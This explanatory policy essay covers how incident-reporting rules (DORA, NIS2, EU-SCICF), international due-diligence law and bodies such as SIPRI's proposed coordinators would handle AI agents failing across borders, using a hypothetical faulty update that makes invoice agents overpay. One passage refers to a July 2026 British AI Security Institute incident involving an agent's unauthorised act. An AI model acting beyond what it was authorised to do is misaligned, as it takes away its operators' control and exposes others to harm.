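In 2024, the European financial authorities began setting up EU-SCICF, a framework for coordinating responses to systemic cyber incidents. It gives supervisors, central banks and other authorities a way to share information and align their decisions in a crisis. It does not take over a bank's recovery or direct companies outside finance. For cyber incidents in general, the EU has one network of national technical response teams and another of crisis managers, called EU-CyCLONe. Both networks depend on somebody recognising that problems in different places are part of the same incident.

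Incident reporting rules are supposed to help contain failures that spread across organisations and borders. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), a financial firm must report a major technology incident within four hours of classifying it as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. The EU's NIS2 directive, which covers sectors such as energy, transport and health, requires an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. Some companies, such as furniture makers, would normally fall outside both laws. Even when incidents are reported, one faulty AI model could affect a bank in one country and an energy company in another, and nobody might connect the two reports unless both named the model.

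*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026), a non-binding research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, lists shared reporting of serious AI-enabled cyber incidents among its priorities.

### What states owe each other

International law might also require governments to act before a failure. In Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally*, the nonprofit Partnership on AI says states "arguably" have a duty of due diligence over agents that people develop or deploy in their territory. A state would have to try to prevent or reduce harm to other states, and to companies and individuals abroad, whether from malfunction or misuse. On this view, a government that knew about a dangerous agent service and did nothing could be in breach even if it had no part in running it.

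The argument is reasonable, but states disagree about how far due diligence applies online. The Partnership on AI also identifies practical obstacles. A private company's agent does not act on behalf of a state, and responsibility usually covers foreseeable harm, while an agent may do something nobody predicted. No central body enforces the rules, and political divisions often prevent the UN Security Council from acting. With better incident reports, a government would find it harder to argue that it could not have foreseen a type of failure that other governments had already described to it.

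Attribution could be simpler when a government runs the agents itself, as the British AI Security Institute did in its July 2026 incident. But it is still unsettled whether an agent's unauthorised act counts as conduct of the state.

### Who would coordinate today

No organisation is responsible for coordinating the response when AI agents fail across borders. The UN has a new scientific panel on AI to assess evidence and a Global Dialogue for discussion. SIPRI suggests that the International Telecommunication Union, the international network of AI safety institutes and the industry's Frontier Model Forum could coordinate joint tests of different developers' agents, which no existing framework requires or enables. Such tests might reveal failures earlier, but the proposal does not put any of these bodies in charge of an emergency.

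Suppose a faulty model update makes invoice agents in France, Australia and Brazil overpay suppliers on the same morning. If banks run the agents, the French banks must report under DORA, and the European authorities can convene their crisis group. Australian and Brazilian regulators would follow their own rules, and technical teams in all three countries could exchange information through existing professional networks. If furniture makers run the agents instead, their banks have only carried out valid payment instructions and may have no technical incident to report.

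The model's developer would probably lead the response in practice, because it could withdraw the update for everyone. It would have to judge whether doing so might stop an essential service, without knowing which companies relied on the agents. If companies had downloaded the model and ran it on their own machines, the developer could not withdraw it, and each company would have to find out about the fault and switch off its own copy.
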